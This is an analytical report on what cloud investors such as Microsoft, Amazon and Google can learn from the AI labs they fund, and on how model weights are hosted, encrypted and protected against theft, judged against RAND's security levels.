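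Microsoft's rights can also complicate OpenAI's acquisitions. In 2025 OpenAI tried to buy Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, for about $3 billion. The deal collapsed that July, and press reports attributed the failure partly to Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's intellectual property, which would have extended to Windsurf's. Microsoft sells a competing coding tool, GitHub Copilot. The prospect of sharing Windsurf's secrets with Microsoft was enough to have this effect, even if none were shared. The October 2025 terms excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware from Microsoft's rights, but the companies announced no similar exception for software businesses that OpenAI buys.

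### The case for giving Microsoft this much

Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI and built custom supercomputers for it when, by Nadella's account, nobody else was willing to take the risk. Nadella testified that access to the technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest. If OpenAI had kept all its secrets, it might have developed much less technology worth stealing.

The arrangement also protects customers. Within days of Altman's dismissal in November 2023, hundreds of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Hospitals, banks and software companies that build on a model need it to keep working through a crisis like that, and a second company with the weights and the right to use them can keep running it. The arrangement also has a security benefit, because if OpenAI's staff walked out, Microsoft could still monitor any copies on its own machines for intruders.

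A second company with access could also check the lab's safety claims. OpenAI's own researchers might miss a dangerous flaw, or their managers might play it down before an important launch. Unlike most outsiders, Microsoft has both the expertise to notice such problems and enough influence to make OpenAI take them seriously.

In June 2024 The New York Times reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board to review such releases, and Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft went ahead without its approval. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in the tests, then acknowledged that Bing had run a small trial with an early version of the model. Microsoft's early access had made it possible for the model to reach the public through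 Bing before its safety review was finished.

Microsoft's incentives are also mixed. It is a large shareholder in OpenAI and sells products built on OpenAI's models, so safety delays cost it money. When Suleyman demanded the o1 documentation, he was trying to make Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI, and OpenAI had an ordinary commercial reason to refuse. A lab could more easily trust a reviewer with no competing models to see its methods.

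Microsoft also needs different access to keep a service running than to review a model's safety. To keep a service running, it needs the weights and the code to run and adapt them, and it keeps its rights to those through 2032. It could better judge whether a new model is safe if it knew how OpenAI trained the model and could examine unreleased versions. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's rights to that information end before its rights to the weights and code, and they end immediately if the panel verifies AGI, which is when a second opinion on safety would be most valuable.

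## What other cloud investors obtain: research, staff, data and early models

No lawsuit has exposed Amazon's and Google's contracts with Anthropic as Musk's case exposed Microsoft's with OpenAI, so the best documentary evidence about them is still the FTC staff study. In January 2024, the FTC issued compulsory orders covering Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It used its 6(b) power, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of an offence. The companies sent in answers and internal documents until September 2024, and FTC staff published their findings in January 2025.

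Those documents are more than two years old, and Anthropic has since signed far larger deals with both investors. To protect trade secrets, the staff combined or anonymised details, and they blacked out many names and quotations. The staff were studying competition, so they recorded what the partners agreed to share rather than what a thief could have taken.

Many of the findings concern "at least one" partnership. Such a finding may describe only Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Microsoft's rights there are well known. A finding about "multiple" partnerships is more informative. Only one of the three partnerships involved OpenAI, so the finding must also apply to at least one of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

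| What the cloud company obtained | How widely FTC staff found it | Which companies fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to some core technology, in certain cases with a right to test or sell it | Multiple partnerships | Amazon or Google (or both), and probably Microsoft |
| Staff working inside the partner company | At least one partnership | Microsoft had this right at OpenAI; unknown for Amazon and Google |
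| Model outputs, which it planned to use to train its own models | At least one company | Unknown |
| Help with the design of its own AI chips | Multiple companies | Amazon and Microsoft, by their own account |
| The lab's financial and performance figures, as a contractual right | At least one partnership | Unknown |
| Advance notice of the lab's important decisions | At least one partnership | Unknown |

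### Core technology and methods

FTC staff counted models, training methods and related source code as a lab's core technology. They found that multiple partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of that technology, so Amazon or Google must have had access to some of Anthropic's.

This seems to contradict The Information's early 2024 report that neither Amazon nor Google had access to the weights of Anthropic's models, but both accounts could be true. Both companies were already selling Claude through their clouds. A company that sells a model has access to it in one sense, and a right to commercialise it, even if its staff cannot open the file containing the weights. The finding would fit ordinary resale, but also a much broader arrangement in which the investor read Anthropic's training code.

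The staff also found that the partnerships would give cloud companies direct access to leading models' specifications, development methods, and testing and deployment processes. The word "specifications" may suggest more than the staff meant, since their example was OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Access to development methods is more serious because it could help an investor build a rival model.

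Early in its partnership with an AI lab, one cloud company listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among the potential collaborations it hoped for, along with use of the lab's models for research. A rival would value these insights highly, but the lab may never have agreed to share them.

At least one cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" that would let it learn about frontier models until its own were competitive. In another internal document, which the FTC also quoted in a blog post about the study, a cloud company worried about waiting for its own models to mature. It expected that working with a lab would help it learn the "art" of refining such models sooner.

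Other investors were less eager to compete. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made little sense to pay for generative AI twice, once through the lab and again through their own researchers. Such an investor has less use for a lab's methods, although it may later decide to compete. Microsoft relied heavily on OpenAI before it hired Mustafa Suleyman to run its own AI division.

At least one company in the study was concerned enough to write about the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research. There is nothing improper about an investor wanting to learn, though, and the labs presumably knew what they were signing. A lab might also judge that its partner would struggle to copy it even with some of its methods.

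### Engineers on loan, and engineers for hire

At least one partnership allowed the two companies to exchange employees, according to the FTC. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. They could join teams at the partner company, develop products with them and spend most of their working time there.

Microsoft's right to place staff at OpenAI would be enough to explain this finding, so the finding is not evidence that Amazon or Google had engineers inside Anthropic, though it does not rule that out.

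What these engineers learn depends largely on their work. One company wanted its senior staff, including data scientists, to help its partner run models faster, improve fine-tuning, support training and research new architectures. An engineer who makes a finished model run faster has to know how that model is built. One who researches architectures would also learn about models not yet built, and might remember which promising ideas had failed.

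The labs also got help from these arrangements. They met their cloud partners regularly to fix problems that were holding up their work, and the cloud companies' engineers could help them avoid server failures. A long training run uses thousands of machines, and the people who built those machines are often best able to repair them. A lab that kept those people away from its code might have to do without their help or spend months training its own specialists.

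Investors can also acquire knowledge by hiring the people who have it. In 2024 Microsoft made a deal with Inflection, Google with Character.AI, and Amazon with Adept. Each deal brought the start-up's chief executive to a senior job at the larger company. Character.AI's chief executive, Noam Shazeer, became one of three people leading Google's work on the next version of Gemini.

None of these three deals belonged to the partnerships under study, but they show that a ban on embedded engineers would achieve little by itself. A competitor could still offer a lab's researchers more money, whether or not it owned shares in the lab. Embedding can give an investor longer access to the lab's secrets than hiring does, because the lab keeps the researcher and may go on sharing new methods for years, whereas a researcher who leaves stops learning them.

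### Outputs and training data

The cloud company that planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs also expected those outputs to help it judge the benefits of high-quality training data. So the outputs could help it decide what other data to buy or create.

A second cloud company told colleagues or its partner lab that it was interested in direct access to the lab's data. Microsoft can be only one of these two companies, so at least one of Amazon and Google either planned to train models on Claude's answers or was interested in Anthropic's data.

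The study does not establish whether the first company carried out its plan, or how many answers it collected. A few thousand answers might teach a model a particular style or task, while many millions could pass on a much wider range of skills. Labs' standard terms restrict the use of outputs to build competing models, so permission to use them this way would be a real concession even if the investor received no weights.

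Labs can also receive data from their cloud investors. In at least one partnership, the lab sought or planned to seek training data from the cloud company's own products. The large cloud companies run search engines, shops, office software and other services, which hold text and images that nobody can legally collect from the public web. An investor that shares such data may expect something similar in return.

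### Chips, sales figures and advance notice

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all design AI chips, and a leading lab is an ideal customer to test them. Anthropic has said it works closely with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip designer, on future generations of the Trainium chip. OpenAI has helped Microsoft refine and test its Maia chip.

To design a chip around a lab's models, engineers need to know how large the models are, how precise their calculations must be, and how the lab divides the work among thousands of chips. They also need to know how these things will change, because a chip takes years to develop. The FTC quoted one cloud company as calling its partnership "a multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". Such forecasts could reveal roughly how big the lab's next models will be and when it hopes to train them, though they would not let anyone run the models.

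Chip design can also affect who stores the weights. At the time of the study, Amazon and Google offered their chips only through their own clouds, so a lab that adapted its models to those chips had to put the weights in Amazon's or Google's data centres. Moving to another cloud takes work. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move to Microsoft's cloud, and FTC staff inferred from a note attached to some of its public code that its engineers were still moving code 17 months later.

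Investors may also receive business figures. At least one cloud company could see how many customers its partner lab had on the lab's own service, and viewed weekly revenue trends. At least one partnership's contract required the companies to exchange financial and performance information. One company in the study described a lab's financial information as "very sensitive". It would help a competitor decide which products to copy and what to charge, but would be of little use to someone trying to steal the weights.

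A cloud company gets some of this information by selling models. It can see which models its customers use and how often, including models from labs in which it owns no shares. At least one company compared the use of its own models with the use of other developers' models and considered the results in business decisions. A lab with no cloud investor would face the same exposure if it sold its models through the big clouds, so investment is not the only cause.

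Consultation rights depend more directly on the partnership. At least one cloud company's senior executives could consult with the lab or advise it, and at least one company had a right to advance notice of important decisions. The companies varied in how much they used these rights.

Some investors also wanted early access to new models. One cloud company said its "core ask" was to get models and updates at the same time as a competitor. Under at least one partnership, the lab could not offer substantially better models through its own service than through its partner's cloud. Such a rule helps the cloud company's customers, who might otherwise wait months for the best model. But it makes it harder for the lab to keep a new model on its own machines for a few weeks while it checks that the partner's security is good enough.

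The harm from all these channels depends on who at the investor receives the information. If a data-centre planner knows how many chips Anthropic will need next year, Anthropic will probably get them on time, but a team building a rival model can use the same forecast to plan around Anthropic's next launch. After the study, the FTC listed as an open question how cloud companies share information between their AI developers, investment divisions and cloud teams.

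There is a little evidence that the barriers were weak on the financial side. At least one cloud company said publicly that its decision to invest was separate from the lab's promise to spend on its cloud, and that different teams had handled the two. But FTC staff found documents suggesting that multiple companies regarded them as linked. This does not mean that those companies let training methods pass freely between teams, since a company can coordinate its investments with its sales and still have excellent controls on technical secrets.

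### The contracts Anthropic published

Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October 2026 is much more recent and names the companies involved. Rijo sorts its 33 exhibits into groups, which include the investors' rights agreement, five financing agreements and fourteen other contracts that Anthropic considers material.

The fourteen contracts include employee share plans, severance and office agreements, a credit agreement and a chip lease. Rijo's list has no general contract for storing Claude on an investor's machines or selling it through an investor's cloud, which is the kind most likely to set out who may handle the weights and what happens after a breach. The financing agreements may contain some of these terms, but their main purpose is to pay for chips and computing.

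The largest financing agreement is with Broadcom, which has committed up to $42 billion. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom for a quarterly fee, and Broadcom will accept notes, a form of debt, in place of cash. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt. The rate is 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Broadcom has good reason to ask whether Anthropic can repay it but much less reason to ask how Anthropic trains Claude. Unlike Google and Amazon, Broadcom does not sell a leading model of its own.

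Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and some of Amazon's money depends on computing capacity. Google cannot tell whether Anthropic has met a revenue target without seeing the company's revenue figures. Amazon presumably knows how much capacity it has delivered, but may learn from the agreement how much Anthropic expects to need. Neither condition requires an investor to see the weights or the training code.

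Anthropic redacted chip prices, revenue targets, the units of capacity and several of the prices at which debt can convert into shares. A competitor would find this information useful, so Anthropic has an ordinary commercial reason to hide it, and the redactions are not a sign of a secret licence to Claude.

The investors' rights agreement probably covers any reports that Amazon and Google receive as shareholders. In private American companies, such an agreement typically gives large investors regular financial statements and a right to inspect the company's books. Those rights usually end when the company lists its shares, because it must then publish its financial statements. If Anthropic's agreement is typical, the listing on 19 November 2026 ended them. US rules also generally prevent a listed company from giving important unpublished information to selected shareholders unless they agree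 to keep it confidential.

But a listing would not normally end Anthropic's duty to report to an investor under a cloud or financing contract. Amazon can see how many of its own chips Anthropic uses without a shareholder's right of inspection. Confidentiality clauses in those contracts may limit what Amazon does with the information, and they usually outlast the work they cover. Anthropic could sue under them if it found out that Amazon had misused its secrets.

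Amazon can convert its notes into shares only while its stake in Anthropic is no more than 12%, and it chose not to waive this cap for the listing, Lichtenberg reports. Since Amazon already holds 14.6%, it appears unable to convert the notes for now. The cap may matter to competition regulators, but it does little to protect Anthropic's secrets, because Amazon's engineers would see as much of Claude with a 12% stake as with the 23.6% that full conversion would bring.

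In its final prospectus, Anthropic describes the conflicts of interest with its cloud investors as "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". It warns that these investors may learn from its operations, and may put their own computing needs, or those of rivals they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. Companies have legal reasons to warn investors about anything that might go wrong, so this is poor evidence that Amazon or Google has misused information, but better evidence that Anthropic does not regard its contracts as a complete defence. The warnings Lichtenberg quotes concern business insight and computing capacity, not theft of the weights.

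The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed Anthropic's early partnerships with Amazon and Google and did not open a full investigation into either. In September 2024 it found that the Amazon partnership did not qualify under merger law, because Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined market share were too small. Two months later it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. Material influence means some ability to steer a company's policy. The Google decision is therefore reassuring about control but has little bearing on secrecy, because an investor without such influence could still know a great deal about the company's models.

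### Amazon's new position at OpenAI

In February 2026 Amazon, already an investor in Anthropic, announced an investment in OpenAI. At the same time, OpenAI agreed to develop customised models for the Amazon teams that build products for customers. Since April, OpenAI has also been free to sell its other models through Amazon's cloud.

OpenAI could provide a customised model without handing over any weights. It could adapt the model itself and let Amazon's products query it, or let Amazon's engineers adapt it through a controlled service. But if OpenAI runs the model in Amazon's data centres, Amazon will have custody of it. The announced deal did not include a licence to OpenAI's research methods like Microsoft's, and there is no good evidence that Amazon has one.

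Amazon's position may still make both labs more cautious. Its engineers could work on Claude and on OpenAI's models in neighbouring teams, or even the same one. An engineer who helps Anthropic fix a slow training run in March may fix a similar problem for OpenAI faster in June because of that experience. This could happen without the engineer copying a file or intending to betray anyone. Microsoft, which has now also invested in both labs, faces the same difficulty.

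### Early use of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because of its hacking ability. Instead, the company gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The launch partners included four of Anthropic's investors: Amazon (through its cloud business), Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

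Anthropic probably had reasons other than their investments for including Amazon and Google. These companies make or run software that much of the world depends on, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports free software, was also a launch partner.

Glasswing gave the partners early use of the model but not a copy of its weights. This was still useful to a company that builds its own models. Google's researchers, for example, could have learned what a rival's best model could do before most competitors knew, although a contract may have limited how they used the model's answers. The head start was fairly short, because on 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

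Early access to a model like this also creates a risk of misuse. An intruder who took over a partner's account, or a dishonest employee, could have used Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in other people's systems. Each organisation that joined added accounts for Anthropic to monitor. Anthropic could cut off an account as soon as it noticed misuse, but it could not cut off access to stolen weights.

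However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the clouds through which Anthropic sells Claude, and those clouds also hold many other companies' secrets. If the model helped them fix flaws that a foreign intelligence service would otherwise have found, early access may have made Claude's weights harder to steal. How much harder depends on which flaws the partners found and how quickly they fixed them.

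## Weights on an investor's machines: how hosting works and who can reach them

When a cloud company sells a lab's model, it often holds a copy of the weights in its data centre. Its ability to access them depends mainly on who runs the software that loads them and who controls the decryption keys.

### From storage to deletion

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) is a public design for running a model on machines the lab does not trust. (Pattern Labs, a security company, is now called Irregular.) Anthropic's real systems may differ from the design, but any hosted model goes through roughly the same stages.

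Before hosting begins, an unencrypted copy of the weights exists on the machines where the lab finished training the model. The lab's staff have the most direct access to this copy, and if the lab rented the machines, the host's staff may be able to reach it too. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying this copy once an encrypted one is ready. Another option is to train inside protected hardware, so that even the lab's employees never have direct access to the weights.

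The lab encrypts the weights and uploads them to the host's storage. A storage administrator could copy the encrypted file and a technician could steal the drives, but neither could read the weights without the key. They could still keep the encrypted data in case the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

A separate key management service guards the key and lets only approved programs use it, so the list of approved programs needs as much protection as the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief who took over an administrator's account at the lab could decrypt everything after a simple edit to that list. The lab's own administrators could do the same, and so may the cloud company's staff if their company runs the key service.

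Next, a server in the data centre starts a loading program, which fetches the key, decrypts the weights in the server's memory and passes them to the AI chips. The chips need the weights in readable form because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are still too immature for models this large, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. On an ordinary rented machine, the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory", according to *Security Model*, a customer guide from the Canadian AI lab Cohere.

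In practice, only some of the provider's staff could reach the weights. Cloud servers run a hypervisor, software that divides one physical machine among several tenants, and engineers who can change it could let themselves read a tenant's memory. Firmware suppliers, which write the software built into chips and circuit boards, could also gain access. A dishonest employee or an intruder at one of them could plant a flaw long before the server reached the data centre.

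The weights remain readable while the server is handling requests, which may be for weeks. A popular model runs on many servers at several sites, where technicians regularly replace failed parts. If the lab becomes suspicious, it can refuse to release the key again, which stops new servers from loading the model, but servers that have already loaded it keep their readable copies until someone shuts them down.

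When the lab leaves a host, the host clears the servers and deletes the stored file. The lab also has to revoke approval for old versions of the loading program. Otherwise, an attacker who found a flaw in an old version could run it and request the key.

Training exposes more than inference. The machines hold the lab's training code and data alongside the weights, and software regularly saves copies of the unfinished model so that a crash does not waste the whole run. Researchers also need to open and change the weights, which makes it harder to lock people out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design covers only inference. Amazon is Anthropic's main training partner, so it probably has custody of some models that Anthropic has not yet decided to release.

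### Who runs Claude and OpenAI's models

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells models from many labs through Amazon Bedrock, and it runs Claude there itself. Anthropic's staff "have no access to the inference infrastructure", according to Anthropic's developer guide *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*. Google likewise runs one of the two versions of Claude on its cloud itself, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. In both cases the cloud company owns the machines and operates the software that handles readable weights.

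Anthropic also runs Claude itself on rented machines. Google Cloud offers a version that Anthropic manages, but inference still runs on Google's cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*. Microsoft sells Claude through Microsoft Foundry, its marketplace for AI models, where customers can choose a service that Anthropic operates on Azure machines. In both cases Anthropic controls the loading program, while the cloud company controls the building, the physical network and normally the hypervisor.

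Foundry customers can also choose a version that is closer to plain resale. Microsoft handles sign-in and billing, and Claude runs on "Anthropic infrastructure", according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. A reply on Microsoft Q&A, the company's support forum, describes the same division of work. AWS similarly sells Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates. Anthropic says this service uses a separate pool of machines from both Bedrock and Anthropic's direct service.

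AWS began a limited preview of OpenAI's models on Bedrock on 28 April 2026, the day after OpenAI and Microsoft announced a looser agreement. In June, it made GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 generally available on Bedrock's own inference engine, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, followed in September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

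OpenAI's models on Azure very probably follow the same pattern. Microsoft has long run its Azure OpenAI service in its own environment, separate from the systems behind ChatGPT. Nadella has also claimed that Microsoft could keep serving the models without OpenAI, which makes sense only if Microsoft's staff know how to operate them.

| Service | Who runs the model | Where it runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
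| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Amazon's machines |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Machines that Anthropic manages, perhaps rented from Amazon |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google's machines |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Google's machines |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Microsoft's machines |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | "Anthropic infrastructure", which may include rented machines |
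| OpenAI models in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Amazon's machines |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Very probably Microsoft | Microsoft's machines |

Amazon therefore has custody of leading models from two competing labs, and runs both labs' models itself. The labs restrict who can use some of these models. Bedrock and the Google-managed service both include Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to a limited group. In August, Amazon added GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained for cybersecurity work, for eligible customers (Amazon, 2026). Restricting customers' access does not reduce what a thief inside the data centre could take.

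For Microsoft Foundry customers, Anthropic puts seven of its Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models on Azure, but it serves the stronger Fable and Mythos models only from its own infrastructure. This may not reflect distrust of Microsoft, since Anthropic lets Amazon and Google run Fable and Mythos and may not have prepared Azure's servers for them yet. Microsoft may also hold copies of Claude models under Anthropic's separate contract for computing power.

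It isn't obvious which arrangement is safest. When AWS runs Claude, a dishonest Anthropic employee cannot reach the copies on Bedrock's servers, but Anthropic cannot search those servers for intruders either. AWS's outside audits and certifications, including several for US government work, cover Bedrock, but AWS warns that its standard programmes do not cover Claude Platform on AWS. A lab that runs its own service on rented machines keeps the host away from the loading program, but the lab then has to secure that program.

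Resale keeps the weights away from the reseller, but they still have to run on someone's hardware. Anthropic rents much of its computing power, so weights it withholds from Microsoft may well be on Amazon's or Google's machines.

### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing is meant to let a lab use a machine without having to trust the machine's owner. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, it works like this:

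1. The processor sets aside an isolated environment, which engineers call an enclave, for the loading program. The hardware stops all other software from reading the enclave's memory, including the hypervisor, and disables the tools that engineers normally use to watch a program run.
2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key of its own. This signed proof, an attestation, also contains a temporary public key from the enclave.
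3. The enclave sends the proof to the key service, which checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of the programs the lab has approved.
4. If both are right, the key service encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key. Only the enclave can open the reply, so the host's software can carry the message but can't read it.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and loads them into the AI chips.

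A doctored program would have a different fingerprint, so the key service would refuse its request. But the proof only shows which program is running, and an approved program can still contain a mistake or a back door. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that both companies be able to inspect the source code. They also suggest that each company build the program from that code and check that the results match, because a host that built it alone could add a way to copy the weights.

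AI chips complicate the last step because they are separate from the main processor. Some, such as Nvidia's H100, can create their own protected environment and receive the weights encrypted. The alternative is to attach a chip without these features to the enclave on the main processor. The weights then travel unencrypted between the two, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that this approach is "not airtight".

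A leading AI chip has a few hundred gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model has to be split across several chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the links between chips out of their design. Nvidia advertises encryption for those links in its Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300 chips that run Claude on Azure, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Anthropic does not necessarily use that encryption.

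The cloud companies have made progress too. In 2024, AWS set a goal of leaving infrastructure operators no way to access customers' AI data, including model weights (AWSInsider, 2024). In September 2025, it gave customers a way to verify the software on the machines they rent, including those with AI chips (AWS, 2025). Before then, customers could lock their own administrators out of such a machine but could not verify that the lock was in place.

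AWS has also built Mantle, a new inference engine for Bedrock, around the same idea. AWS engineers cannot log in to Mantle's servers, because the servers have no remote-login tools, and the servers accept only software with a valid signature. The parts of Mantle that handle weights also produce attestations, according to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*. AWS's promise covers customers' prompts and the model's answers, but a server that nobody can log in to should protect the weights as well. Customers reach Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, through a different entry point to Bedrock, so these protections may not all apply to them.

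### How much the lab still has to trust its host

AWS says its key management service gives its operators no technical means of accessing customers' data. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that a cloud company running the key service could bypass the access rules and use the service to decrypt the weights.

Both could be right, because AWS is describing what its engineers can do with the current system, while Pattern Labs and Anthropic are considering what the company could do if it tried to bypass it. In a conference presentation, AWS (2026) pointed to a 2023 outside review of its security claims and to a new component this year with mathematical proof that it keeps tenants apart. This is good evidence that an AWS engineer acting alone would struggle to read a lab's weights, but much weaker evidence about what Amazon's management could order, because Amazon designs the system and can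 change it.

A lab can keep the keys on its own machines instead, or with another company. It then has to build a secure key service, connect it to the data centre over an outside network and check every attestation correctly. If it gets a check wrong, it could release the key to a fake enclave. The lab could also run the key service inside the enclave, which RAND, a research organisation, effectively requires at its two highest security levels. This is difficult because some enclaves have no permanent storage for a key.

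Whichever option the lab chooses, it should record every use of the key. For an especially risky model, it can also keep the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. A thief would then have to act during one of those short periods or attack a server that had already loaded the model.

Even if the keys are held elsewhere, the lab depends on whoever signs the attestations of what the machine is running. On Amazon's Nitro servers, Amazon's own hardware signs them. A signature from an independent chip maker gives better protection, because the host cannot simply issue a false one. Nvidia is independent of the cloud companies, but it is an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

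Physical access is harder to defend against. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical attacks on memory among the risks to their design. In 2025, university researchers showed that someone with inexpensive equipment and physical access to a server could defeat the memory protection of leading processors and extract keys used to sign attestations. Chip makers generally don't promise that their products will stop such attacks.

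A stolen signing key could be more useful to a thief than the contents of one chip, which may hold only part of the model. With the signing key, the thief could make a fake enclave look genuine. If the lab's key service accepted the forgery, it would release the decryption key for the whole model.

A technician would still have to find a suitable server, get time alone with it and explain why it had gone offline. Data centres use locks, cameras and access logs to prevent this, but the host runs those controls, so they work much better against a technician than against the host's senior managers. The argument in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* depends largely on this difference.

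The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, aims to ensure that attacking an enclave is not "economically or logically viable", which is a weaker claim than making theft impossible. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote this definition. Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on the value of the data inside the enclave. Few thieves would pay a team of hardware specialists to read one company's payroll, but the weights of a leading model might justify the cost.

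### How long a copy would take

A thief who can read the weights still has to copy them out. Transferring a one-terabyte model with a trillion weights would take a little over 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, or about nine days at 10 megabits a second.

A lab can therefore gain a lot of time by limiting how fast data can leave its servers. The limit need not slow the service for customers, because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. If a word takes six bytes, a thousand customers who each receive text at 50 words a second need only about 2.4 megabits a second in total. (Images and video need far more.) With nine days to spot unexplained traffic, the lab has a reasonable chance of stopping the transfer, whereas 13 minutes might not give the security team enough time to respond to the first alert.

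The network limit has to apply to the whole site. A thief who could send different parts of the model from 100 servers, at 10 megabits a second each, would finish in a little over two hours. A network limit also would not stop someone from carrying a drive out.

Outbound limits are most useful against hackers and dishonest employees who cannot change them. An investor that runs the network can change them, because they are settings on equipment that its own engineers administer. A lab could write its own limit into the loading program, and attestation would prove that the limit was there. But this limit would control only what the program sends, so it would not stop someone from reading the weights directly from the server's memory.

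The investor might be able to copy the weights to other machines it owns in the same data centre, where the outbound limit would not apply. Fast links between servers can carry 400 gigabits a second, enough to copy a terabyte in 20 seconds. If the lab could see only its own servers, it would have to rely on the investor's logs to detect the copy.

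## What security standards ask of a partner that holds weights

Most discussion of weight security uses a five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). The report, based on interviews with more than 30 experts from labs, government and the security industry, describes 38 ways to steal weights, five grades of attacker and the measures a lab would need to stop each grade. RAND offered the levels as rough guidance, not as a standard for certifying labs, but companies have since used them in their own safety policies.

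### RAND's catalogue and levels

Attack routes range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Several involve business partners. Thieves can attack a vendor that has access to the lab's data, as when hackers used a subcontractor's stolen credential to take millions of US government personnel records. An investor can also use financial or legal leverage to force the lab to give it access, perhaps years after an investment that looked innocent. Or the lab's own leaders may give an outsider access, often secretly and for payment.

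RAND's example of leverage is a US government accusation that Huawei used legitimate business with American companies to steal their trade secrets. Huawei only loosely resembles a cloud company that owns shares in a lab, so the accusation is weak evidence about how likely such an investor is to do the same.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Insiders | Copies of the weights | Suppliers | Third-party data centres |
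| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic training and access logs | Encryption where practical | Lab checks the reputation of important software | Ordinary cloud is acceptable |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Outside the threat model | On servers only, with all access logged | Security team reviews each new supplier | Ordinary cloud is acceptable |
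| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Background checks; at most 20 people can make copies | A few central locations; several people approve each new copy | As secure as the lab, if they could reach the weights | Separate cloud network and unshared machines |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Screening modelled on the US nuclear weapons programme | Isolated, with hardware limits on outgoing data | No access to the weights | Ordinary cloud is probably unsuitable |
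| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works alone | Fully isolated network or special tamperproof hardware | Only extremely trusted sources | Protection equal to that for top-secret material |

RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a lab at SL2, but its security scale does not cover them until SL3. A lab at SL2 therefore has little assurance against a dishonest employee of its own, let alone one at a cloud company.

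SL3 lets a lab rent machines, but it seems to rule out the way Amazon runs Claude. It requires that "No third-party service has access to the weights", and on Bedrock, AWS operates the software that decrypts and runs them. SL3 also assigns physical security to the lab or a high-end security firm rather than the building's owner, whereas cloud companies normally guard their own buildings.

Another, more permissive SL3 measure allows arrangements in which suppliers could access the weights, if their security matches the lab's. RAND also expects security teams to adapt the measures to their circumstances. Anthropic could argue that Bedrock's locked-down servers achieve the same result by other means, but it could not claim to follow SL3 exactly.

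It is hard to meet SL4 while selling access to a popular model. RAND suggests that hardware should limit the data leaving a protected area to, for example, 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 12.7 kilobits a second, which is enough for roughly five customers who each receive 50 six-byte words a second. A host could serve more customers from many small protected areas, each with its own limit, but that would weaken the protection. RAND says the right threshold needs more research, and its experts disagreed about whether such limits work.

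At SL4, RAND also recommends vetting investors so that they cannot put improper pressure on a lab's security, and refers labs to US government guidance on foreign ownership, control or influence. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are American companies whose influence is commercial, so a check for foreign control would probably raise few objections. Vetting an investor only when it buys shares would also miss any leverage it gains later, such as a ten-year cloud contract that the lab cannot easily leave.

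### Where a lawful licence falls outside the scale

RAND's study covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. A company that receives weights it has a right to is not stealing them, so the scale is little help in judging whether the lab should have granted that right.

If OpenAI met SL4 in its own buildings and then delivered a model to Microsoft under licence, there would be a second copy behind defences that OpenAI does not control. RAND lists less secure copies among its attack routes, because a thief needs to reach only the least secure copy. OpenAI could make SL4 a condition of a new licence and ask for the right to check compliance. But Microsoft already has its rights, so OpenAI would need Microsoft's agreement to add that condition now.

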